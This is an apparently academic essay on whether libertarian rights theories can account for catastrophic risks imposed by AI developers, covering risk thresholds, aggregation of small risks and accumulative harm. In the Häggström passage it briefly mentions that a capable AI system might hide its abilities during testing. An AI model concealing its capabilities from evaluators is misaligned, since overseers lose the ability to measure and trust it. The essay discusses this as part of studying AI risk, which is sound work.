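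Torpman's last addition is an indirect way to object to a risk. Suppose a neighbour's activity sends a few molecules onto your land, which you don't mind, and also creates a danger, which you do. The danger may not cross your boundary, but the molecules do, so you are entitled to refuse consent to the activity, and your reason can be the danger. This would apply to many AI developers, because data centres use electricity and power stations often burn fuel to produce it. Someone afraid of an AI catastrophe could refuse consent to a training run if exhaust from powering it reached their land.

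But it seems wrong that the exhaust should matter. On Torpman's argument, a company that ran its computers on solar power might infringe nobody's rights while imposing the same risk of catastrophe. The argument could also give people a veto over things that are none of their business. Nozick thought that painting one's house a hideous colour crosses no boundary, but the house reflects light into the neighbour's eyes. On Torpman's argument, the neighbour could forbid the colour, unless having a visible house of his own counts as consent.

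Torpman concludes that if none of these additions applies, nobody does wrong unless the risk materialises. He recommends that people who impose such risks buy insurance so that they can pay for any damage. That is sensible advice for an oil company, but an AI catastrophe could make insurance useless, just as it would make Nozick's compensation useless. So even with his additions, the strict view may not imply that an AI developer acts wrongly if its risk goes unnoticed.

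### Photons, itches and ordinary life

If the theory is strengthened to cover every risk, however, it forbids far too much. Friedman's best-known example shows that this problem already arises with tiny physical effects. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house plainly violates his rights. But if he has an absolute right to decide what enters his property, a beam no brighter than a flashlight violates them too, and a person who lights a lamp near a window needs permission from everyone who can see it. The same applies to the carbon dioxide in a person's breath.

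Implied consent justifies turning on a lamp, as Friedman himself suggests, because nearly everyone who might object also turns on lights, but it does not justify flying over people who never fly or driving past people who have no car. Torpman is willing to accept that many such impositions wrong people who have not consented. He says that the first industrialists wronged neighbours who had not agreed to breathe their smoke, and that most other moral theories would also condemn them.

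Sobel thinks rights would forbid far too much if they protected people as strongly against small harms as against large ones. He imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much of it has landed on their skin, and the itch is never worse than annoying. Under such rights, justifying a single itch would take as much social benefit as justifying the theft of someone's kidney. So many people would itch that almost no benefit would be large enough. Sobel concludes that these rights would shut down much of the world's economy and perhaps forbid most uses of fire. Libertarians value rights because they leave people free to live as they choose, but these rights would leave people free to do very little.

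Zwolinski's longer paper, also titled *Libertarianism and Pollution* (2014), adds the "problem of interconnectedness". A libertarian might escape Friedman's objection by counting only acts that do noticeable harm as rights violations. But then the theory gives no grounds for objecting to the most serious pollution, which, like the danger in Nozick's puzzle, builds up from acts that each do little or no harm. Libertarians therefore have to avoid permitting collective disasters without forbidding ordinary life.

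### Can libertarians soften the rule?

Sobel examines several attempts to find a position between these extremes. Nozick proposed letting people cross boundaries if they pay full compensation. Sobel imagines someone like the billionaire Howard Hughes, who has plenty of money, no interest in what factories produce and a horror of contamination. If no payment would satisfy him, he could stop a factory that makes his air only very slightly dirtier. People on two remote islands might also endanger each other slightly by lighting fires and have no means of paying each other. A defender could let a court set a reasonable payment and ignore eccentric demands. This would not help the islanders, and Sobel objects that it overrides people's own judgement of what is good for them, which Nozick wanted to avoid.

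Three other philosophers, Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, consider a man who is putting out a dangerous fire and accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards, where it flicks someone's hand. Most libertarians don't want to say that he violated her rights. The three therefore suggest four possible exceptions to full self-ownership, which one may accept in any combination:

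- **The crossing was very unlikely.** Sobel objects that this would permit a lottery with a small chance of taking someone's organs. A defender can reply that the lottery takes the organs on purpose, and restrict the exception to side effects. But Sobel also points out that many unlikely crossings can add up to a likely one, which is the main difficulty for any risk threshold.
- **The harm was trivial.** This would leave pins and pennies unprotected. Again, a defender can restrict the exception to side effects, since a thief takes the penny on purpose.
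- **Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.** Sobel thinks this excuses the agent from blame but does not show that the victim had no right. If she sees the danger coming and he can't, she may still defend herself. A defender could keep the exception for genuine surprises, but it would not help an AI developer that already knows about the risk.
- **The benefits to others were enormous.** Sobel replies that ordinary pollution infringes too many people's rights for this to justify it. A defender might say that giving up fire and transport would itself be a catastrophe. That may justify industry as a whole, but nobody prevents a catastrophe by mowing one lawn.

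Otsuka, writing alone, suggests a narrower right, which forbids intentionally using someone as a means by forcing her to sacrifice life, limb or labour but does not rule out every unintended injury. Sobel imagines a man who blows up his own house to build a new one, knowing that the explosion will destroy part of his neighbour's body. The man does not violate this right, because he doesn't use the neighbour for anything. Nor would an AI company violate it by accidentally killing millions of people. A defender could add a weaker right against being harmed as a side effect. Sobel leaves open whether that would work, and Otsuka does not attempt it.

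Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, argues that rights to one's body and property would be useless if nobody could exercise them without infringing someone else's. He concludes that minor intrusions cross no boundary unless they are malicious or wanton, and he lets convention settle which intrusions are minor. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds a similar "moderate view", on which the broad outlines of property rights are natural but law or convention must fill in the details (Econlib, 2014). Sobel warns that libertarians can't rely too heavily on convention, because most people's idea of property also allows some redistributive taxation. He adds that Mack's proposal depends on what counts as preventing people from exercising their rights.

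Defenders of strict rights against AI risk can still use Mack's reasoning to reply to Friedman. A rule against training dangerous AI systems without consent would leave people free to drive, fly and light lamps. Torpman makes the same point about luxury emissions, which people can give up and still live their lives. But anyone who defends the rule this way accepts that the size of a risk matters, because they are claiming that the risk from AI is too large to count as minor.

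*Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*, a reply to Zwolinski, argues that pollution and bans on pollution both impose burdens on people. It therefore recommends a compromise that imposes as little as possible, perhaps with one side paying the other damages. That would permit lamps, but it replaces a side constraint with a goal, which Nozick's theory was designed to avoid.

Sobel suggests that the strength of a right varies continuously with the probability and seriousness of the harm. For example, an act that threatens a given amount of harm might be permissible only if it does at least twenty times as much good. On this view, you may borrow a stranger's tennis racket without asking if you need it to save a life, but you may not take his kidney. Sobel offers the number only as an illustration and doesn't apply the view to AI. If it were applied to AI, no developer could dismiss its contribution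 to the risk as too small to matter. If a developer created a 0.5% chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 40 million, so its system would have to do at least as much good as saving 800 million lives.

Under Sobel's scale, rights lose the rigidity that libertarians value. Sobel points out that it would allow the government to take a little from the rich to help people in serious need. Zwolinski, in the IEA's *Libertarianism and pollution*, expects any workable solution to have consequences of this kind and to push libertarians towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith and David Hume. The scale would also allow a company to endanger everyone on Earth without asking them, if its product were expected to do enough good.

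## Can a risk threshold work if everyone stays below it?

Most people who believe in rights want to permit everyday risks, such as those of making toast, and forbid grave ones, such as playing Russian roulette on someone else. The natural compromise is a *risk threshold*, a level of probability or expected harm at which imposing a risk begins to violate a right. People need consent to impose risks above that level, but not below it. Anyone who defends a threshold has to say where it should be set and what follows when twenty agents each impose a risk just below it.

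### Where to draw the line

Nozick considers three ways of setting the threshold. The simplest is a single cutoff probability for every harm. But if the cutoff were one in 10,000, a one-in-5,000 chance of a bruised shin would violate a right and a one-in-20,000 chance of death would not. So perhaps the cutoff should be lower for more serious harms. The neatest way to do this is to say that an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm to that person, the probability p times the severity H, reaches some fixed value V. The cutoff probability is then V/H, so a harm that is a thousand times worse has a cutoff a thousand times lower.

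The threshold now depends on V. One option is to set V equal to the harm done by the least harmful act that violates a right when the harm is certain. Suppose that act is stealing a penny and, purely for illustration, that dying is as bad as losing $10 million. V is then one cent, and the cutoff for a risk of death is one in a billion, which is roughly the risk that Smith attributes to making toast. But the strict natural-rights tradition also forbids stealing a pin, or anything else, so there is no least harmful theft to use for setting V. As we consider smaller and smaller thefts, V approaches zero, and the threshold ends up forbidding every risk.

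Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way for this tradition to draw the line, but he suggested a possible solution in a footnote. Probability varies continuously, so any cutoff other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary to someone who considers only probability. A theory might instead start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability. These might justify a particular cutoff, or they might determine which risky acts are allowed without one, so that the theory sometimes forbids one act but permits another with a higher expected harm. Nozick added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either kind.

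An arbitrary line can be acceptable when someone has the authority to set it. A legislature, for example, can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour without believing that driving at 71 is a different kind of act. In Nozick's state of nature, nobody has the authority to set such a line.

McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that Nozick's argument can be answered, but that rights theories fail to handle risk for a deeper reason. They test each act against the claims of individuals, so they have trouble when an act exposes many people to a small risk each. McKerlie also doubts that it helps to replace a right not to have one's arm broken with a right not to be exposed to a certain risk of a broken arm, because someone still has to say how much risk is too much.

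### A right against high risks only

Thomson suggested, and then rejected, the *High-Risk Thesis*, which holds that people have a right against others imposing high risks of harm on them, but no right against lower risks. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, rejects it too. He thinks people have a right against every risk of harm, however small.

Making toast is still permissible, because McCarthy, like Sobel, allows an act that infringes a right if it does enough good, and requires less good when the expected harm is smaller. Speeding needs a stronger justification than making toast does, such as a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances no amount of good could justify exposing someone to a very high dose of radiation. McCarthy argues that this sliding scale makes a line between high and low risks unnecessary.

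He also describes a case in which the threshold seems to lead to the wrong answer. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose that one in 100,000 is a high risk and one in a million is not. Then only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. Yet pouring it into the river is far more dangerous. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person downstream will die.

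McCarthy's explanation is that each of the million people has a right against the risk, and that these rights somehow combine into a stronger constraint. He admits that nobody has a clear theory of how they combine. McKerlie, who devised the case on which McCarthy based his, concluded, more pessimistically, that rights theories cannot deal with it. In his version, the people at risk are farmers, who could transfer all their farms to one person or corporation. He points out that the new owner's rights would then forbid the dumping, but he thinks the dumping is objectionable even if the farmers don't make the transfer.

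Smith thinks McCarthy's view trivialises rights. If making toast infringes a neighbour's right, a preference for toast over bread must be enough to override that right. McCarthy's view also has trouble with a case in which a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, but doing this for fun would still be an outrage. McCarthy's explanation is that the man intends to impose the risk, whereas someone making toast merely foresees it. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken, and who pulls the trigger because somebody has promised him a slice of toast for doing so. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better.

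Smith proposes the sort of theory Nozick called for in his footnote. He keeps a threshold but bases it on how *normal* the harm would be, meaning how little special explanation it would need. If the stranger is shot, nobody will wonder how that could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a toaster kills the neighbour, people will look for faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith thinks people have a right against an act if it would be fairly normal for that act to harm them. His theory also solves the river problem, because if it would be normal for someone downstream to be harmed, it would be normal for some particular person to be harmed, and that person's right is infringed.

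Smith does not apply this to AI, but the same reasoning works for agents as well as victims. If it would be normal for one of twenty AI systems to cause a catastrophe, then it would be normal for some particular system to cause one, and its developer would fail the test. But if each system could cause a catastrophe only through some bizarre combination of failures, it would be just as bizarre for any of the twenty to cause one, or any of twenty thousand, because abnormal risks never add up to a normal one. So this threshold cannot explain what is wrong with a total risk of 9.5%, or even 95%, if every developer passes the test. Smith notes that one could accept a probability threshold alongside his own, but then the problem of small probabilities adding up returns.

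### Forty million deaths or one two-hundredth of a death

Nozick's expected-harm test gives very different figures for an AI developer depending on whether one adds up the harm to different people. A 0.5% chance of killing everyone on Earth means 40 million expected deaths in total, but the expected harm to each person is 0.005 of a death, or a one-in-200 chance of dying.

Nozick's formula uses the figure for each person, as an individualist would, since no single person suffers 40 million deaths. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) calls the underlying principle "Only Individuals Have Claims". A group has no point of view of its own from which to complain.

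It follows that the number of people in danger doesn't affect whether the developer violates a right, only how many people the developer wrongs. A 0.5% chance of killing everyone and a 0.5% chance of killing one hermit are either both above the threshold or both below it.

This is less lenient than it sounds, because one in 200, or 0.5%, is a high risk by the standards of this literature. For the sake of argument, McCarthy treats one in 100,000 as high, and Smith at one point uses a threshold of one in 500,000. A 0.5% risk is 500 times McCarthy's figure, so a developer that imposed it would violate everyone's rights by itself, whatever the other nineteen did.

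A strict threshold also limits the total risk fairly well if there are only a few agents. If twenty developers each imposed a risk just under one in 100,000, the total would be about one in 5,000. It would take roughly 10,000 such developers, or 10,000 such releases, to reach 9.5%. The total can become large when there are very many contributions or when the threshold is high. All twenty developers in the original example would pass a threshold of 1%, for instance.

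Even a strict threshold allows risks that look terrible from a less individualistic point of view. A developer that exposes everyone to a risk of death just under one in 100,000 would be responsible for nearly 80,000 expected deaths. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system kills everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not conclude that such a risk is always wrong, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses. But he thinks the expected death toll deserves very serious weight, and a purely individual threshold does not take it into account.

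The gap between the two figures is widest when nobody knows who will die. Suppose an AI system creates a 0.5% chance of an attack that kills eight million people in one region, and everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among them. Each person's risk is one in 200,000, which is below McCarthy's figure, but the expected number of deaths is 40,000. McCarthy's river example has the same structure on a much smaller scale.

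### Selling the factories

Moving the line cannot solve every problem with thresholds. A threshold usually applies to one act by one agent, and people can divide both.

Rabinowitz's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), illustrates this with a change of ownership. A man owns a group of factories that together endanger the neighbours, who are afraid and receive no compensation for their fear. Rabinowitz believes that Nozick would treat running all the factories as a single activity by one person. The neighbours may therefore tell the owner to reduce the combined risk or shut the factories down.

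The owner sells each factory to a different buyer. The buyers keep the factories running, so the neighbours face the same danger as before. But the neighbours can no longer protect themselves, because none of the new owners runs a factory dangerous enough to prohibit. Rabinowitz does not see how Nozick can avoid the conclusion that a mere change of ownership would take away their protection.

Rabinowitz leads up to the puzzle with a case in which two protection agencies operate on opposite sides of a lake, and the wind carries pollution from one side to the other. The pollution is a health hazard and frightens the people it reaches, but no single factory emits enough to justify closing it. Without the polluters' consent, the downwind agency may only make them pay for damage they actually cause. Rabinowitz observes that we are inclined to treat the upwind agency as an individual who ought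 to control what its members do together. Nozick can't treat it that way, because the factory owners act independently and he judges each risky act in isolation.

The factory example can also be applied to AI systems, which Rabinowitz did not discuss. Suppose a company plans to release twenty systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the threshold is 1%. Releasing all twenty would create a risk of 9.5%, so the company may release only two, which together carry a risk of just under 1%. To release the rest, it splits into twenty companies with different owners and one system each. Every new company is below the threshold, but the same engineers release the same systems from the same data centres, and everybody's chance of dying is still 9.5%. It may be higher if the new companies race one another.

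The rule would also discourage developers from merging. If twenty small companies merged to stop racing each other, their permitted activities would become a single forbidden one, even if the merger made everyone safer.

A defender of Nozick could reply that the split is a sham if the same people still control all twenty companies. He could also say that nobody can sell more than he owns. If the neighbours had a right to have the factories' combined risk kept below some level, perhaps each buyer takes on part of the seller's duty, just as someone who buys a field may have to let the neighbours keep using a path across it. This reply would suit Nozick's theory, which already holds that what people own depends on how they acquired it. But it works only if there was originally a single owner. Twenty companies founded separately by different people would have inherited no such duty. They could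 go on creating a danger that the twenty fragments of one company could not, though the people in danger would have little reason to care about the difference.

McKerlie's farmers can make the dumping of the chemical impermissible by merging their farms. The factory owner can do the reverse, making his pollution permissible by dividing his factories. The physical danger stays the same in both cases.

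### One developer and many small releases

If the threshold applies to each act, a developer can stay below it by dividing its releases, without selling anything. McKerlie credits the philosopher David Lewis with the example of "repeated non-offenses", in which someone does a series of risky things to one person. Each is below the threshold, but together they put that person in great danger.

Häggström worries that AI releases could each stay below a risk threshold and still add up to a large risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed that each person name the highest probability of human extinction they would accept from AI development as a whole. Aaronson called this number a person's "Faust parameter" and gave his own as 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, writing in August 2025 before OpenAI released GPT-5, warns against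 applying such a number to each release. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of other companies' models. If these risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the thirty-fifth release, because 0.98^35 is about 0.49.

The obvious remedy is to count all of a developer's releases together. But if each release is permissible, why aren't all of them? Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that it is harder than it seems to permit a small risk and object to what happens when people keep taking it. He starts with two judgements that most people accept:

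- It is wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone else's life.
- It is permissible to expose a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit. For example, you may drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway.

To show that these conflict, he imagines someone who has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. A reliable antidote is certain to save his life but won't help his headache. A chancy antidote will almost certainly do both, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

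1. You may give the chancy antidote to one victim.
2. If so, you may give it to any number of victims, one after another.
3. If you give it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will be spared a headache.
4. So you may make it nearly certain that one person dies for every 999,999,999 headaches you cure.
5. If it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is wrong to make that outcome nearly certain.
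6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life.

The last line contradicts the judgement about headaches. Dougherty does not say which of the two judgements to give up.

Many people will want to reject the second step. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we can usually ignore a very small chance, unless someone will take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake about independent risks. Suppose you leave home on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether you should go back depends on the risk that day, not on how often you took the same risk last week. If a thousand such risks are not worth a thousand small conveniences, then one risk is not worth one convenience.

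He makes an exception for risks that affect one another. In his example, children escape a sinking ship in a small lifeboat. The chance that the lifeboat sinks is one in 100 million with one child aboard, and it doubles with each additional child. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not, because she would raise the risk to one in 25 million.

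Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that Dougherty's argument depends on an ambiguity. Write ◆ for "it is permissible that", and A1, A2 and so on for giving the antidote to each victim. The second step could mean either of these:

- ◆A1 and ◆A2 and … and ◆An: each act is permissible.
- ◆(A1 and A2 and … and An): it is permissible to do all of them.

Dougherty needs the claim that doing all of the acts is permissible, but the fact that each risk is small supports only the claim that each act is permissible on its own. Similarly, if you have promised not to do both of two harmless things, you may do either one, but not both. A threshold can therefore permit each of a developer's releases and still forbid the whole series.

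This is a good reply when there is one agent. A developer with a limit of 1% may release any two of its twenty systems and can choose which two. But if twenty developers have one system each, each may release its own, and nobody does the forbidden thing, which is releasing all twenty. Kirkpatrick was answering an argument about a single agent, so he explains why repeating a small risk can be wrong, but not who acts wrongly when a different person is responsible for each repetition.

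The risks Dougherty discusses are also easier to justify than those an AI developer imposes. The victims he describes face a risk for their own benefit, and he assumes that they have no rights against the person who helps them. An AI developer endangers people who may get nothing from its product.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the common view that people may keep taking small risks even though some will surely end in disaster. Francis asks how much such risks should count. In his main example, you can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Removing that risk saves 800 lives on average. According to the most popular non-utilitarian views, you should save the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is too weak to count against certain death.

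Francis disagrees. He considers a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian, but not both. Each New Yorker again has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, but surely you should save the 800. So a claim against a small risk of death counts against Ted's claim. Francis then argues that the strength of one person's claim can't depend on how many others share it, or on whether all the deaths would happen together. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore also count in the original case, where either everyone dies or nobody does. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would have this all-or-nothing form.

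On Francis's view, small risks of death can count against certain death, but they do not make minor harms irrelevant. He accepts that preventing enough migraines could matter more than preventing the death of one randomly chosen person. To make this seem less shocking, he gives the example of seat-back screens on aeroplanes. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these screens causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, and it is far from obvious that we should stop making them.

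If Francis is right, nobody can dismiss a risk of death merely because it is small, as a threshold does with every risk below it. But he is describing how one person should choose between competing claims. A regulator could use his view to decide that the risk from twenty developers matters a great deal, though not to determine which developer had violated anyone's rights.

### A limit on total exposure

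The remaining option is to apply the threshold to the person at risk. Each person might have a right that the total risk others impose on her stays below a certain level. Selling factories or splitting one release into fifty would not change that total.

An individualist can accept this idea more easily than it may seem. In McCarthy's river case, the total is large only if one adds together the risks to different people, whereas the twenty developers together give each person a 9.5% chance of dying. McKerlie discusses similar cases, which he calls "conspiracies", where different people each do something slightly risky and all the risks fall on one victim. He thinks it is easier to argue that rights are infringed in these cases than in the case of the farmers. He says that judging one agent's acts at a time is less fundamental to a rights theory than considering each victim's claims separately.

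People would still find it hard to agree on a threshold. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. For AI, Aaronson would accept a 2% risk. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. If the right protected each person at the level she chose, the most cautious person on Earth could stop every developer. A single level for everybody would expose some people to more risk than they had agreed to. For a similar reason, Häggström thinks medicine's rule of informed consent is unsuitable for projects that affect whole societies, and he calls for democratic consent instead.

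Someone would also have to measure the total risk. Häggström stresses that there are no reliable estimates of the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe. Tests can't cover every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities during testing. He therefore wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release anything. Without some such rule about the burden of proof, a limit of 2% would settle few disputes, because one side could say the risk was 0.5% and the other could say 20%.

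Even if everyone agreed on a level and could measure the risk, it would be unclear whom the right binds. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the twenty developers release their systems one after another, the eleventh takes the total over the limit, and it can make the complaint about bad timing described earlier. If they all release at once, perhaps all twenty violate the right. But no developer could have prevented this alone, since the total would still be 9.1% if one of them withdrew. A developer's duties would also depend on what strangers do. A woman who lives below a badly maintained dam might already be at her limit. Any developer who endangered her even slightly would then violate her right, but it would be permissible to do the same thing to her sister in another town.

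Dividing the limit equally would give each of the twenty developers an allowance of about 0.26%, so each would have to cut its risk roughly in half. But if more developers entered the industry, everyone's allowance would shrink, and a company could start violating the rights of eight billion people without changing anything it did. A company could also get two allowances by splitting itself in two, just as the factory owner escaped his neighbours' demands by selling his factories.

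## If developers cause a catastrophe together, does any one of them wrong the victims?

Thresholds and allowances apply to risk, before the outcome is known. After a catastrophe, a believer in rights will want to know who wronged the dead. The answer depends on whether one system killed them or many contributed.

### When one system causes the disaster

If the developers' risks are independent, a catastrophe is usually caused by one company's system. That company kills people, and so crosses their boundaries without their consent. The other nineteen also risked people's lives, and perhaps wronged them by doing so, but they did not kill anyone.

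With twenty independent risks of 0.5%, about one catastrophe in twenty is one that a second system would have caused if the first had not. The company whose system caused the catastrophe can then say that its victims would have died anyway. On the usual *counterfactual account* of harm, an act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it, so this company harmed nobody.

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, accepts that account of harm but denies that it settles the question of rights. He imagines a hitman whose admirer secretly follows him on every job, ready to shoot if he fails. The hitman's victims are no worse off for being shot by him, but he surely violates their rights. A flaw shared by all twenty AI systems would create a similar situation, because nineteen other dangerous systems would be in place if the first one did not cause the catastrophe.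 Nozick's theory is compatible with Bowen's view, because a boundary crossing need not leave the victim worse off than she would otherwise have been.

### When no single release is enough

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called a harm *accumulative* when many people's actions together cause it but no single person's action is enough to cause it. In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan (1995) gives the example of car exhaust, which is harmless from one car but can make the air unhealthy when it comes from many.

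In an earlier example, society could absorb fourteen AI releases, but fifteen or more created a 9.5% chance of collapse. To separate harm from risk, suppose instead that fifteen or more releases are certain to cause a collapse that kills eight billion people, and that all twenty developers release their systems. No single release is sufficient for the collapse, and none is necessary, since the other nineteen would cause it anyway.

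Barry and Øverland discuss a smaller case with the same structure in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. Robinson lives on an island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him. If Robinson's death had depended on Tom's load, Tom would obviously have had a strong reason to hold back. If Robinson had already drowned when Tom arrived, it is hard to see what reason Tom would have had. But Tom's load goes in with the others, and Robinson would have died even without it.

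Philosophers developed their answers to such cases mainly for pollution, climate change and factory farming, so applying those answers to AI companies extends the original arguments.

### Perhaps nobody violates a right

Kernohan argues that rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative. He considers two accounts of rights. On the *will theory* of H. L. A. Hart, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, as a lender may demand repayment or forgive the debt. On the *interest theories* of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, a person has a right when her interests are important enough to put someone else under a duty. Kernohan thinks the language of rights works well when there is only one polluter, but that when there are many, regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead of trying to derive rules from their rights.

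Robinson's case shows why both theories struggle. His interest in staying alive is about as weighty as an interest can be, but Tom's holding back would do nothing to protect it, so it is unclear how that interest could give Tom a duty. Giving Robinson control over what Tom does wouldn't help either, because he could order Tom to stop and still drown. Each of the twenty AI companies can make the same point about its own release.

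In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) extends one of Hart's arguments to reach a different conclusion from Kernohan's. He defends a moral right against pollution, which includes a right that others not impose risks negligently, recklessly or intentionally. Other considerations can override this right. On this view, a company that released its system without asking how many rivals were about to do the same would look reckless. But a company that knew for certain that the other nineteen would release theirs could reply that it added no risk for anyone.

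Bowen answers that company by revising the interest theory. In his version, a person has a right against an act only if the act leaves her worse off in some "close" possible world, meaning circumstances that could easily have come about. This explains what is wrong with firing Smith's revolver at a sleeping stranger, since the bullet could easily have been in the chamber. It also explains the case of the two hitmen, since the second could easily have failed to shoot. Bowen adds the more ordinary example of polluting factories that always spring up near one another, each of which would do the damage by itself.

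Extended to accumulative harm, Bowen's theory would compare the collapse with what would have happened if five other developers had held back, making the remaining company's release decisive. If several of its rivals hesitated until the last minute, this could easily have happened, and the victims may have had a right against each of the twenty. If every rival was firmly committed to releasing, it is less clear that they had such a right. Bowen worries about a victim with a hundred more hitmen waiting behind the first, because a world in which they all hold their fire may not be close. He suggests that it may be closer than it looks because the hundred failures to shoot would be so alike, which might also be true of five companies' decisions to hold back. But he is prepared to accept that someone who really is doomed has no right against one more act that would doom them.

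Bowen's theory is still individualist. Each victim holds her right against each developer separately, and the developers do not have to act together or know one another's plans. But the theory doesn't prove that the right exists, because Bowen offers closeness only as a necessary condition for a right.

Denying that Tom does anything wrong also raises a problem, which Barry and Øverland point out. Suppose a passer-by could still save Robinson, but only by imposing a heavy burden on each of the people with shovels. It seems permissible to make them bear much more than a bystander who had nothing to do with the flood. Someone who thinks they are all innocent must either reject that judgement or explain it in some other way. Barry and Øverland do not claim that this refutes the sceptic, whose position they call powerful.

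### The chance of tipping the balance

The philosopher Shelly Kagan approaches the problem as a *consequentialist*, judging acts by their outcomes. He argued in 2011 that a person whose act makes no difference usually did not know this when he acted. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order that kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order should therefore expect, on average, to cause the death of one chicken.

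In the AI example, a developer's release is decisive if exactly fourteen of its nineteen rivals also release. If each rival has an independent 70% chance of releasing, the probability of this is C(19,14) × 0.7^14 × 0.3^5, or about 19%. The developer's release therefore raises the chance of collapse from about 28% to 47%. With eight billion lives at stake, that increase amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths, which no ordinary commercial benefit could justify.

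But the developer's chance of being decisive falls quickly as its rivals become more likely to release. It is 2.7% if each rival has a 90% chance of releasing, 0.2% at 95%, and about one in a million at 99%, which is well below the one in 100,000 that McCarthy treated as a high risk. If all nineteen are certain to release, it is zero. So on Kagan's approach, once most companies are likely to release, each bears less responsibility as the industry becomes more reckless.

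Kagan accepts that one purchase can have an expected effect of zero. If customers know that the butcher will sell exactly 67 chickens today, then he will order 50 whether or not any one of them buys, so none of them has a reason of this kind to abstain. Barry and Øverland object that such cases may be common outside shops. A butcher has a financial reason to match his orders to his sales, but nothing keeps greenhouse gas emissions close to the level at which they start to do damage, and they may far exceed it. Nothing keeps AI releases close to such a level either.

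They also repeat the philosopher Julia Nefsky's point that the benefits of an act may outweigh a very small chance of doing harm. This objection is better for a chicken dinner than for AI, because even a 0.2% chance of tipping the world into collapse amounts to 16 million expected deaths.

AI companies also don't know enough to rule out that their own release would be decisive. Suppose a company is certain that all nineteen of its rivals will release, but the number of releases needed to cause a catastrophe is, as far as it knows, equally likely to be anything from one to twenty. There is then a 5% chance that the number is exactly twenty, which would make the company's own release decisive. Nobody knows where this threshold lies for real AI systems, so Kagan's argument still applies even if companies know one another's plans perfectly.

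A more fundamental objection is that there may be no threshold. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next, but at the thousandth he is in agony. Kagan replies that if someone keeps asking the victim whether he is in pain, he must change his answer at some notch, so at least one notch must feel different from the one before. Like Nefsky before him, Spiekermann thinks this is a mistake (*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, 2014). The victim can truthfully say both that the new setting feels just like the last one and that it now hurts. "Feels just like" is not a *transitive* relation. A can feel just like B, and B just like C, without A feeling just like C, much as a colour can fade from green to orange in steps too small to see.

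Public trust may well erode in this way, with no single release making a noticeable difference. But a collapse is a more definite event than a pain. At some point the banks fail or the power stays off, and people who would otherwise have lived start to die. Kagan's argument is therefore stronger for these deaths than for the gradual damage before them.

Spiekermann sketches his own proposal, which is based on the smallest groups of acts that would together make a noticeable difference. An act is wrong if it belongs to such a group and there is a real chance that all the other acts in the group will be performed, and also a real chance that none of them will. A torturer who turns his dial while the others are still deciding acts wrongly. If the other 999 have already turned theirs, Spiekermann thinks it is permissible for him to turn his too, though Parfit was inclined to disagree. The proposal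 therefore still permits a company to release its system if its rivals have irrevocably released theirs and it knows that its own release cannot matter.

Kagan's approach is individualist in that it holds each developer responsible only for its own marginal risk, and it applies to competitors who have never spoken to one another. But Kagan adds together the expected deaths of different people and lets benefits outweigh them, which Nozick would not allow. Someone who believes in rights could instead treat the 19% as each person's added risk of death and compare it with a risk threshold.

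### Belonging to a harmful set

Parfit had a different answer for people who know they will make no difference. He held that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If two assassins shoot a man through the heart at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither assassin made him worse off, but together they did.

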